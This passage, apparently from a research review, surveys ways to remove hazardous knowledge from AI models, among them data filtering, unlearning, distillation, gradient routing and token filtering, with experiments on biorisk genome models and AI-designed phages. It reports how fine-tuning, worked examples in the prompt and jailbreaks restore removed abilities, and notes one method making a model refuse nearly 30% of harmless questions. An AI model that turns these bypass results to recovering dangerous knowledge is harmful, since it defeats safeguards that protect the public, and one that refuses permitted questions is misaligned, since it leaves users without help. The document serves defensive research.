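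Black and colleagues also tested how well the models could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes Covid-19 escape antibodies. None of the models' training data included that virus. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The original model and the phage control did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, so it had apparently learned something general from other viruses. An existing tool built for the purpose did far better, scoring 0.8. The researchers had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have lowered its scores.

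How well a model generalizes to viruses it has not seen seems to depend on how closely they are related to ones it has. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on every species in a genus except one. In both genera they tried, less than an hour of training on a single high-end graphics processor was enough for the model to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. When they held out a whole genus, perplexity on that genus fell by only about 20% in one virus family, even after much longer training, and did not fall significantly in the other. Close relatives share much of their sequence, so removing one species but leaving its relatives removes very little information, and far less than removing the whole family.

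On mutation effects, fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to that of a protein model whose training data included viruses. Simple probes could also extract useful predictions from Evo 2's activations without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtered model may already contain dual-use knowledge. However, the probes were trained on 5,600 laboratory measurements, including 400 from each viral dataset in the test, so at least some of the knowledge of what mutations do came from those measurements, while Evo 2 provided a useful description of each sequence.

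All of these experiments were done on a computer, checking predictions against laboratory measurements. Nobody built a virus or a protein to test a prediction. Low average scores also provide limited reassurance. Black and colleagues observe that someone planning harm can tolerate far more failures than someone developing a treatment, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a working design could be more worrying than its perplexity suggests.

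### AI-designed phages

Researchers have tested some designs from genome models in the laboratory. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, reports the first complete phage genomes designed with such models. The team used ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects E. coli, as a template. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 produced roughly 300 candidate genomes, of which 16 yielded viable phages. Some of these killed E. coli faster than ΦX174 does.

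The designs went beyond light edits of the template. Electron microscopy confirmed that one phage uses a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the one in ΦX174. Nobody had written these genomes down before, so in one sense the models produced knowledge absent from their training data.

But the models had sources for that knowledge. Evo 2's training data included phages, and the template gave the models a working example to vary. The ΦX174 genome has about 5,400 letters, and a random string of that length would practically never make a living phage. About one in 19 of the models' designs did, because known genomes had greatly narrowed the possibilities. Someone without a laboratory still could not have told which 16 of the 300 candidates worked. Laboratory tests supplied that information, which is worth about four bits per success (log₂ 19).

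The team deliberately excluded viruses that infect people from the training data, Science News reports. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recombine genomes from a class it was trained on into new working versions. It provides little evidence about classes absent from the training data, for which Evo 2's predictions were much worse.

### Models trained only on old text

Filtering hazardous biology out of modern text always leaves some doubt about what the filter missed. A model trained only on text from before a certain date is a cleaner test, because nobody had yet written down the later knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern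 twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computing, but on web text.

One of their experiments tested whether a model trained only on text from before digital computers can learn to program. The researchers gave a series of old-text models and their modern twins HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did much worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with scale. The old-text models' correct programs were all either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example.

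The most interesting success involved a cipher that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the function that encodes a message, and the model had to write the one that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It is a modest piece of reasoning, but it required no new facts, because the model took the notation from the prompt and had already learned the idea of reversing an operation.

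Larger models trained on cleaner text may program much better, so the poor results don't show that old text teaches too little to support programming. Character-recognition software introduces many errors when it converts old books to text. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie came close to its modern twin on tests of language and numeracy. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 also roughly halved the gap between them across the general tests.

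Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can reach discoveries and inventions made after their cut-off date, which is closer to the question of hazardous knowledge. Their examples include Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and patents for the helicopter and for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They do not report running any of these tests.

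General relativity would be a good test of whether a model trained only on text from before 1911 can make a later discovery, because much of what Einstein reasoned from was already in print by then, including an unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury. The number of human chromosomes wouldn't measure insight, but it would be a useful control, since a model with the same cut-off that confidently answered 46 would more likely have read some later text than worked it out. A fair experiment would include both kinds of fact, and correct answers about facts discovered by observation would suggest that later text had leaked into the training data.

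Modern information has already leaked into talkie's training data. An earlier, smaller version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of the text was misdated, and old books can come with modern introductions or footnotes. Modern influence can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation, since talkie's developers used current Claude models to grade its answers and generate practice conversations.

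Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep later text out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. In its conversational training, replies could use only words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. To check for leaked later knowledge, they questioned several models trained on old text about 1,744 historical events from before and after each model's cut-off. Their strict standard required an answer to give the right year and add correct information, while their loose standard did not require the year.

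| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger conversational training set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, conversational version | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low leak rates may understate how much text about later events entered the training data, because the models also failed to recall most of the events that their training text should have covered. If TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of those, a leak rate of 0.6% might mean that around 3% of later events had entered its training text. The rates could also overstate the leak, because each question described the event and some loose answers may be good guesses.

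Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to misdated volumes in its training data. For journals and other series, the library catalogue sometimes gave the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for one from before 1913. A single late volume could spoil a test of whether a model had made a discovery for itself. Similar errors can let documents through a filter for hazardous science. If a filtered model gave a correct answer, its developer would have to work out whether the model had reasoned its way there or learned it from a document the filter missed.

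## Whether skills can be removed in practice

Levine and colleagues' models could write only the simplest programs because their training text came from before digital computers. To make a modern model lack a skill, a developer has to create that kind of gap deliberately. Researchers have tried this with Korean, multiplication, biology and the programming language Lisp, mostly in models far smaller than commercial ones. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence about how quickly a skill returns when someone retrains the model, less about which related skills removal also weakens, and very little about whether worked examples in the prompt can restore the skill.

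### Copying a model that hides the skill

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily they learn a missing skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on English and Korean and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, on text in both languages, until their predictions were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

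Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation. Lee and colleagues use it to make ordinary unlearning last longer:

1. They suppress the skill with an existing unlearning method.
2. They create a new model with random weights and train it to match the suppressed model's predictions on the original training text. The new model copies the suppressed behaviour without inheriting the weights that still hold the skill.
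3. They fine-tune the copy on the forgotten material and measure how fast the skill returns. In the language and arithmetic tests they tried ten learning rates and counted whichever worked best for the attacker.

They tested the approach, or a cheaper variant of it, on three tasks.

| Ability removed | Ability kept | Model size | Original training text | Relearning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 100 million weights | 2 billion tokens | about 8 million tokens |
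| Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | 300 million weights | about 100 million tokens | about 2 million tokens |
| Hazardous biology or cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge | 2 billion weights | 2 trillion tokens | seven types of attack |

On the first two tasks, the distilled copies relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some were nearly as slow as models that had never trained on the material. The outcome depended on how well unlearning had removed the target skill without harming others. The original arithmetic model answered about 87% of questions correctly for every operation. An unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material, cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3%, but it also lowered addition and subtraction to about 80%. RMU lowered addition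 and subtraction further, to 62%, and the copy distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training the model again. The cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the old model remains, and β scales the noise. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it recovers 95% of its performance on the abilities to be kept. Raising α made the skill harder to relearn but increased the compute needed for this repair. With α at 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training text for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the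 training data.

The method did less well on WMDP. The researchers applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, but could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used. With so little text to repair the model, they had to keep α at 0.25. UNDO still slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge scores were 4.88% lower on average, and rival methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. When the researchers raised α to 0.6, the MMLU score fell to 25%, the same as guessing. Lee and colleagues expect a company with the full training data and more computing power to avoid this problem. That is plausible, but no experiment at that scale supports it yet.

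It is also unclear how far these tasks involve skills. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 possible problems. The model may have memorised a times table instead of learning to multiply, in which case the researchers removed a list of facts. WMDP also tests mostly factual knowledge. Korean is a better example of a skill because a speaker has to combine words in new ways, though much of a language is vocabulary.

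### Training a skill into weights that can be deleted

Another approach controls where in the network a model learns something, so that the developer can later delete that part. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which gives the direction of change that reduces the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of this gradient by a mask, usually of 0s and 1s, so that a given document changes only chosen parts of the network.

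In gradient routing, researchers add spare neurons to a language model, route selected words from the unwanted documents to them, and delete the neurons after training. A very short round of fine-tuning on other text repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the material to forget was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When they had labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed the topic better than filtering did.

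It could do this because of an effect the researchers call absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to train the same part. In a separate test, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although nobody had routed them. Absorption would be valuable for removing skills, because nobody could label every document that teaches a model to troubleshoot an experiment.

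In a test on behaviour from the same paper, a simple agent learned to walk to two kinds of square in a grid, with a separate module for each. Deleting one module steered the agent towards the other kind of square, even when the researchers had labelled only 1% of the training data. The deletion changed where the agent preferred to go, but the agent could still walk.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper connected with Anthropic, introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small share of the network's weights for the unwanted subject and treats training text in three ways. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. Some of the text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network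 normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Their first test removed Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights. To imitate a poor filter, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The method left the model slightly worse at English than one trained on filtered data.

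In the second test, researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

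| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The masked model predicted text in the neighbouring subjects worse than the weakly filtered model but better than the strictly filtered one. It kept some chemistry and medicine while learning less biology from articles on those subjects. Its training was also about 6% less efficient for general knowledge. This slower learning may explain part of the masked model's resistance to fine-tuning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, the two ended up recovering the removed knowledge at the same rate.

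GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module, builds on this work. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) evaluate it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* using a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict a type of text as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0 is the ideal for a removed ability. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65.

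Those last two figures are well above zero. A model that has never read a story about a deadline can still predict one fairly well, because it learns most of what it needs from other stories. Many practical skills probably overlap with permitted material in the same way, in which case even perfect filtering would leave the model with much of the skill.

The closest thing to a cyber experiment is GRAM's test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a niche programming language. The main model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million in each of the four areas. The separation was looser than in Shilov and colleagues' method, because specialised text also changed the shared weights about half of the time. GRAM still did about as well as filtering. The score for general text hardly fell, but it covers web pages, code and scientific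 papers, so it could hide losses in closely related fields such as immunology.

The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and a model that predicts such papers badly might still find a flaw in a program. Lisp is closer to a skill because the model had to predict working code. The fine-tuning attack was mild. It used about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models used about 600 times as many. None of these experiments tried to remove laboratory planning or troubleshooting.

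### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering and routing both assume that an ability comes from identifiable training text. This seems true of virology but not of toxicity. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and a group led by Li (not the WMDP team) found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. Both groups used models with fewer than two billion weights, and both suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it well.

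O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini and colleagues' models. Filtering did not consistently make these models harder to fine-tune for harm, and prompts full of examples also broke their safeguards. O'Brien's group had trained its own models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and those models had resisted both kinds of attack. The group therefore thinks the other groups' explanation applies only to what it calls propensities, such as toxicity, and expects filtering to work for precise knowledge that few documents contain.

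They present this as speculation, and the comparison behind it is rough because the two sets of models differed in size, training data and safety training as well as in what the filter removed. A fairer test would filter toxicity out of one copy of a text collection and hazardous biology out of another, train a model on each, and attack both models in the same way.

If the hypothesis is right, whether a developer can filter out a skill depends on how much precise knowledge it needs and how widely the training text teaches it. Lisp should be possible to filter out, as factual knowledge is, because its syntax is exact and few documents contain it. Korean should be too, even though it made up half of the training text in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because a program can easily recognise it. Persuasion is closer to toxicity and should be harder to filter out, because novels, advertisements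 and family arguments all teach it and it requires few exact facts.

Laboratory troubleshooting combines specialist knowledge with a general method of ruling out causes. Filtering would probably produce a model that lacks the specialist knowledge but still reasons well about failed experiments. How dangerous that model is depends on whether its user can supply that knowledge.

### Removing harmful answers in clusters

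Unlearning may affect answers beyond the training examples. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to unlearn a harmful answer to each of 100 harmful requests and to refuse instead. They mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, then attacked the models with 100 different harmful requests. A model that unlearned answers about one crime also stopped giving answers about others, which the researchers call a ripple effect.

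The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded for the untrained requests. Safe Unlearning is the researchers' own method, which combines NPO with refusal training. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions worded to sound dangerous.

| Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | Automated search for a text string | Repeated rewriting | Forced opening words | Harmless questions refused |
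|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training only | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to similarities among harmful answers. The model's activations for harmful replies cluster together, apart from those for harmless replies, whatever the subject. Harmful replies also share steps, such as using false identity papers, and stock openings, such as "Here's a plan". After unlearning, such openings became extremely unlikely in reply to a harmful request but remained likely in reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan.

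This is good evidence that related harmful behaviours can be suppressed together, but weaker evidence that the knowledge behind them has gone. The models still gave useful answers to at least 97% of 100 harmless questions on closely related subjects. One that had unlearned an answer about skimming bank cards could still explain how cash machines work. The models mainly became less willing to answer innocent questions that sounded dangerous, and Safe Unlearning made Llama refuse nearly 30% of those. This suggests that the training mostly changed when the models would help. The attacks used the prompt or forced the first words of the reply, so they don't show how quickly retraining would undo the effect.

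This generalisation was weaker in some areas. Requests for persuasive falsehoods still succeeded fairly often, since there are countless ways to invent a false argument. So did requests whose harm was subtle, such as sorting people's profiles in a biased way, or depended on context. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) goes further and describes generalisation to unseen harmful questions as still insufficient. It proposes listing what a model should keep and making the model forget everything else. Developers would not have to foresee every harmful request, but the model would also lose any legitimate ability missing from the list.

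The ripple effect seems unlikely to work well for removing practical skills, because it relies on harmful answers resembling one another and differing from harmless ones. An explanation of why a dangerous virus failed to grow would look much like an explanation for a harmless virus, so unlearning a few such answers might spread to ordinary virology or not spread at all.

### Worked examples in the prompt

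Lee and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would bring back Korean or multiplication, but not whether solved examples in the prompt would. Shilov and colleagues did not test this either. They expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering when someone supplies the missing information, and they see it as one safeguard among several. Roland and colleagues also define recovery by fine-tuning. It is therefore essentially unknown whether solved examples would bring back a skill that these methods had removed.

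*RepSelect* (2026), another method for robust unlearning, was tested with a few examples in the prompt as well as with fine-tuning. But the tests used existing benchmarks of hazardous knowledge and harmful text, which do not isolate a practical skill. O'Brien and colleagues' sample questions likewise tested what filtered models knew about biology.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The old-text models could do little more than make small changes to working Python functions given in the prompt, which suggests that a few examples cannot replace a whole missing field. But language models learned to translate Kalamang moderately well from a grammar book and sample sentences, so a capable model without Korean could probably regain some of it the same way. The prompts that got past the toxicity filters suggest that tendencies return most easily, perhaps because examples only have to show the model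 how to behave.

A model could use a related ability to recover a skill that has been removed. For example, a model that has lost multiplication but can still add only needs to be shown that 7 × 4 means 7 + 7 + 7 + 7, and it can work out other products. Removing addition as well would prevent this, but the developer wanted to keep that ability. Researchers could easily test the idea by putting solved products of small numbers in the prompt and asking about larger ones. As a control, they could give the same prompt to a model that had never trained on multiplication.

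The models would also have to be larger. Those in the Korean, Spanish and arithmetic experiments have at most 300 million weights, and models of that size are generally poor at learning from a prompt. If worked examples failed to restore a skill in one of them, that might be because the model couldn't learn from the examples rather than because the removal was thorough.

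## Whether removal protects less as reasoning ability grows

Removing the same material might protect less as models become better at reasoning, because a model that is more capable or has more time to think could recover a larger share of the removed answers. Roger conceded this in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. The recovery fraction used for documents in the prompt can measure this share if thinking time or a search tool replaces the added text. For a filtered model, the comparison is with an otherwise identical model that kept the material.

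A more capable model might recover more of the removed knowledge because it uses its prompt better, infers more from what it still knows, or searches more effectively. The cause matters to a developer because the company hosting the model can screen documents and restrict a search tool, but can only detect inference by reading the model's reasoning.

### Evidence that better reasoners recover more

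In the closest test of the claim, *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Each model then got a programming problem that it could solve within the time limit only by using that algorithm or an equally fast one. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt a copy of the same model commented on what had gone wrong. Some prompts also contained a hint.

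| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint | Algorithms recovered without a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B, with thinking | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, but the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, succeeded more than four times as often without hints. Part of that difference is programming skill, since the Instruct version also did worse when the prompt explained every step. Dividing each model's score without hints by its score with the full explanation roughly corrects for this, and gives 14% for the Instruct version, 42% for the Thinking version and 48% for Gemma. Reasoning still makes a large difference after this correction, but tripling the model's size adds little.

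It is less clear that the models were inferring the algorithms. When Zhao and colleagues questioned Gemma about Dijkstra's algorithm after unlearning, about a quarter of its responses still revealed something about it, and the model then solved 88% of the problems. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and only stopped four thinking models, with up to 31 billion weights, from writing an algorithm's name. Success fell by an average of 23 percentage points, which suggests the models normally rely on the name to recall the method. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the scores after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent.

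Even that limit is uncertain, because unlearning also damaged reasoning. Gemma's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, was 82.2% before unlearning. It fell to 53.3% after Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm and to 45.6% after it unlearned how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step used in file compression. Gemma never recovered either algorithm without a detailed hint, but it might have done so if its reasoning had not been damaged.

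More attempts at a problem made the Thinking version succeed more often on algorithms already within its reach, but did not help it recover new ones. Without comments on its failures, it wrote less in each round and solved 20.5% of the problems. Its own comments raised this to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%, but it recovered ten algorithms in all three conditions. Every model without a hint failed on the same nine of the 20 algorithms, including all six with the highest difficulty ratings.

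Thinking seems to help much more with suppressed facts than with absent ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the passage. Models designed to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall without thinking. For facts they had not stored, the figure was 5% to 15%, or up to 20% according to another part of the paper.

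Nobody had removed these facts on purpose, and most could not have been deduced from others. But the result suggests that as models think for longer, unlearning that only suppresses knowledge will weaken faster than filtering that keeps it out of the training data. It also complicates the usual evidence, because a stronger model that recovers more after unlearning may be better at remembering what the method failed to erase.

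Qian and colleagues found that attacks on unlearned models often recovered more answers to multi-hop questions than to direct ones. This finding compares types of question, so it does not show that a more capable model recovers more than a weaker one.

### Reading and searching

Evidence that more capable models make better use of the prompt is mixed. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models of several sizes on descriptions of how a chatbot behaves, then tested whether they could behave that way without the description in the prompt. Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them, including when the description was in the prompt.

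In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes in two families, with up to 13 billion weights. The largest models were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the prompt, but twice as prone to copying irrelevant words from it. Neither trend measures how well a model learns a true fact it lacks.

In the algorithm experiment, hints helped all three models by similar amounts. Step-by-step hints added 40 percentage points for Qwen's Instruct model, 42 for its Thinking model and 38 for Gemma. The five reasoning models tested on enzymes also scored similarly once they had the relevant passage. Models may already read well enough that greater ability adds little when a document states the answer. They have more room to improve when they have to extend the document to a new problem.

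Better search is the least tested of the three causes. The experiments that gave unlearned models a search tool used small models, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had no unfiltered copy for comparison. A stronger agent should choose better queries and search for longer, but nobody has shown how much more of the removed knowledge it would find.

### Filtering single tokens

The best evidence against declining protection comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. Radford had seen the need for this with GPT-2, an early language model that was trained on English pages but picked up some French because a few of them quoted French sentences. A document filter must either keep such fragments or discard a mostly harmless page.

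They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve what the model knew about biology. To label the text, they used a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can describe, and picked out about 600 related to medicine. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, then marked neighbouring tokens too, so that the filter would catch "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

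Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them in the input with a placeholder. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and measured how well each predicted medical papers.

Both kinds of token filtering worked better than document filtering, and all of the filters had more effect on larger models. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The document filtering result is plausible given Shilov and colleagues' experiment on biology, where two document filters were equivalent to cutting computing power to 1/20 and 1/25 in a model with 254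 million weights.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models that were trained. Computing power for models trained in this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model probably used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computing power would be smaller than any in the main series.

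The 1.8-billion-weight models were also tested on medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on two of them, with no noticeable loss in other subjects except a slight drop in biology after token filtering. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the main text and up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. Smaller models, even unfiltered, did too badly on such questions for a useful comparison. The trend with size is therefore based only on text prediction, because the question scores come from a single model size.

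An attacker using fine-tuning needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge to the largest model after token removal as after RMU, and this advantage grew with model size. Yet for every method, including filtering, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Glarou and Jaggi, who suppress medical knowledge during training on filtered text, also report a better trade-off in larger models between resistance to fine-tuning and performance on other text.

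### Why a filter can get stronger and still be bypassed

These results compare a filtered model with unfiltered ones. The gap can widen while the filtered model itself improves. Suppose an unfiltered model's error on medical text falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, where C is the computing power used in training, and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, in proportion to C⁻ᶠ, with f smaller than b. The filter's equivalent cut in computing power then grows in proportion to

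C^(1 − f/b)

If f is half of b, training with 100 times as much computing power makes the equivalent cut 10 times larger. At medical text, the filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with 10 times as much computing power as the one it matched before. Rathi and Radford find that filtered models improve more slowly with scale than unfiltered ones, as this example assumes.

A widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is good evidence that the filter works, but it does not show that the filtered model is becoming less dangerous. That depends on what the filtered model can do for someone seeking help with a weapon.

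The tests also measure only what the model can produce immediately from memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small filtered model scores 25% on questions about the removed subject and its unfiltered twin scores 45%. Thinking raises the filtered model's score by one point, a twentieth of the gap. A much larger filtered model scores 30% against its twin's 90%, and thinking raises its score to 60%, which closes half the gap. The two sides could both be right in a case like this, because the effect of filtering measured from memory triples, from 20 points to 60, while thinking recovers a much larger share of what was lost.

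Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering might eventually shrink with scale, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that slipped past the filter or that a search tool supplied. In their tests, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in an already low error rate made filtering much less effective.

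Larger models seem to retain more of their training data. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages. A fact on an unpopular page may still appear on many other sites, so this does not show that one document missed during removal is enough for a model to learn a fact.

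A developer can respond by filtering more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that a filter that removes a lot of harmless text along with the medical text still works well if the model is large enough to learn other subjects from what remains, though it lowers performance somewhat in every subject. They also expect filtering to keep helping monitors, since a model that has to work out removed knowledge writes more reasoning about it.

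### The missing experiment

Neither body of evidence settles whether protection declines. The models used to study token filtering have at most 1.8 billion weights and answered without extended reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models documents but tested only one size, 6.9 billion weights, so they could not measure a trend. The algorithm experiment used models that reason well but had unlearned the material imperfectly. The strongest commercial models reason far better than any of these, and no company has published results comparing a filtered version of one with an otherwise identical unfiltered version.

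Extrapolating from medicine to weapons is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Roger warned that experiments on smaller models would be an imperfect guide to a large training run, where the filter has to work the first time.

To settle the question, researchers would have to train pairs of models at several sizes, one of each pair on filtered text and the other on the full text. Both would then need the same training in how to reason, with none of the removed subject in it. A harmless subject such as medicine would do. The questions should separate answers that follow from what remains from those that somebody had to observe, because only the first kind should yield to longer thinking alone. Each pair would answer them under four conditions:

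| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Immediate answers from memory | What the filter kept out of the weights |
| More and more thinking time, with no documents | Inference from remaining knowledge |
| Related documents that do not contain the answer | Use of the prompt |
| A search tool | Search, combined with reading and inference |

Researchers should also run every test on the unfiltered twin, since thinking and searching help a model that kept the knowledge too. For the search test, they should give every model the same fixed collection of pages, so that none benefits from a page the others could not reach. They should also plant a known number of documents about the removed subject in some of the filtered training sets. If larger models learn much more from ten stray documents than smaller ones do, the filter is failing because of leaks rather than better reasoning.

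If the share of removed knowledge that models recover rises with model size or thinking time for answers they can derive, but stays flat for facts that must be observed, developers could keep relying on filtering for much of virology but not for software. If the share rises only in the search test, restricting the search tool would help more than improving the filter. If it stays flat in every test, the claim that protection declines is wrong, at least for the sizes tested.

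Academic groups could train the smaller pairs, but the largest would be very expensive because a company would have to pay for its biggest training run twice. A cheaper approximation may be to train a filtered model further to restore the removed knowledge, which Rathi and Radford report can be done fairly efficiently. A company that already filters its data could do this to a private copy of its best model and publish how the two compare when both are allowed to reason at length.

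## How much delay and cost partial removal adds

A safeguard adds friction when it makes a harmful project take more time, money or expertise without making it impossible. Removing knowledge from a model can add friction because someone who wants knowledge the model cannot recover has to get it some other way. How much friction it adds depends on how much the missing knowledge would have helped and how easily the person can replace it.

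### A project with four steps

Suppose a harmful project has four independent steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of finishing is then the product of the chances of success at each step. The table uses invented numbers to show a novice's chances with different kinds of help.

| Help available | Find a method | Plan the work | Carry it out | Fix what goes wrong | Whole project |
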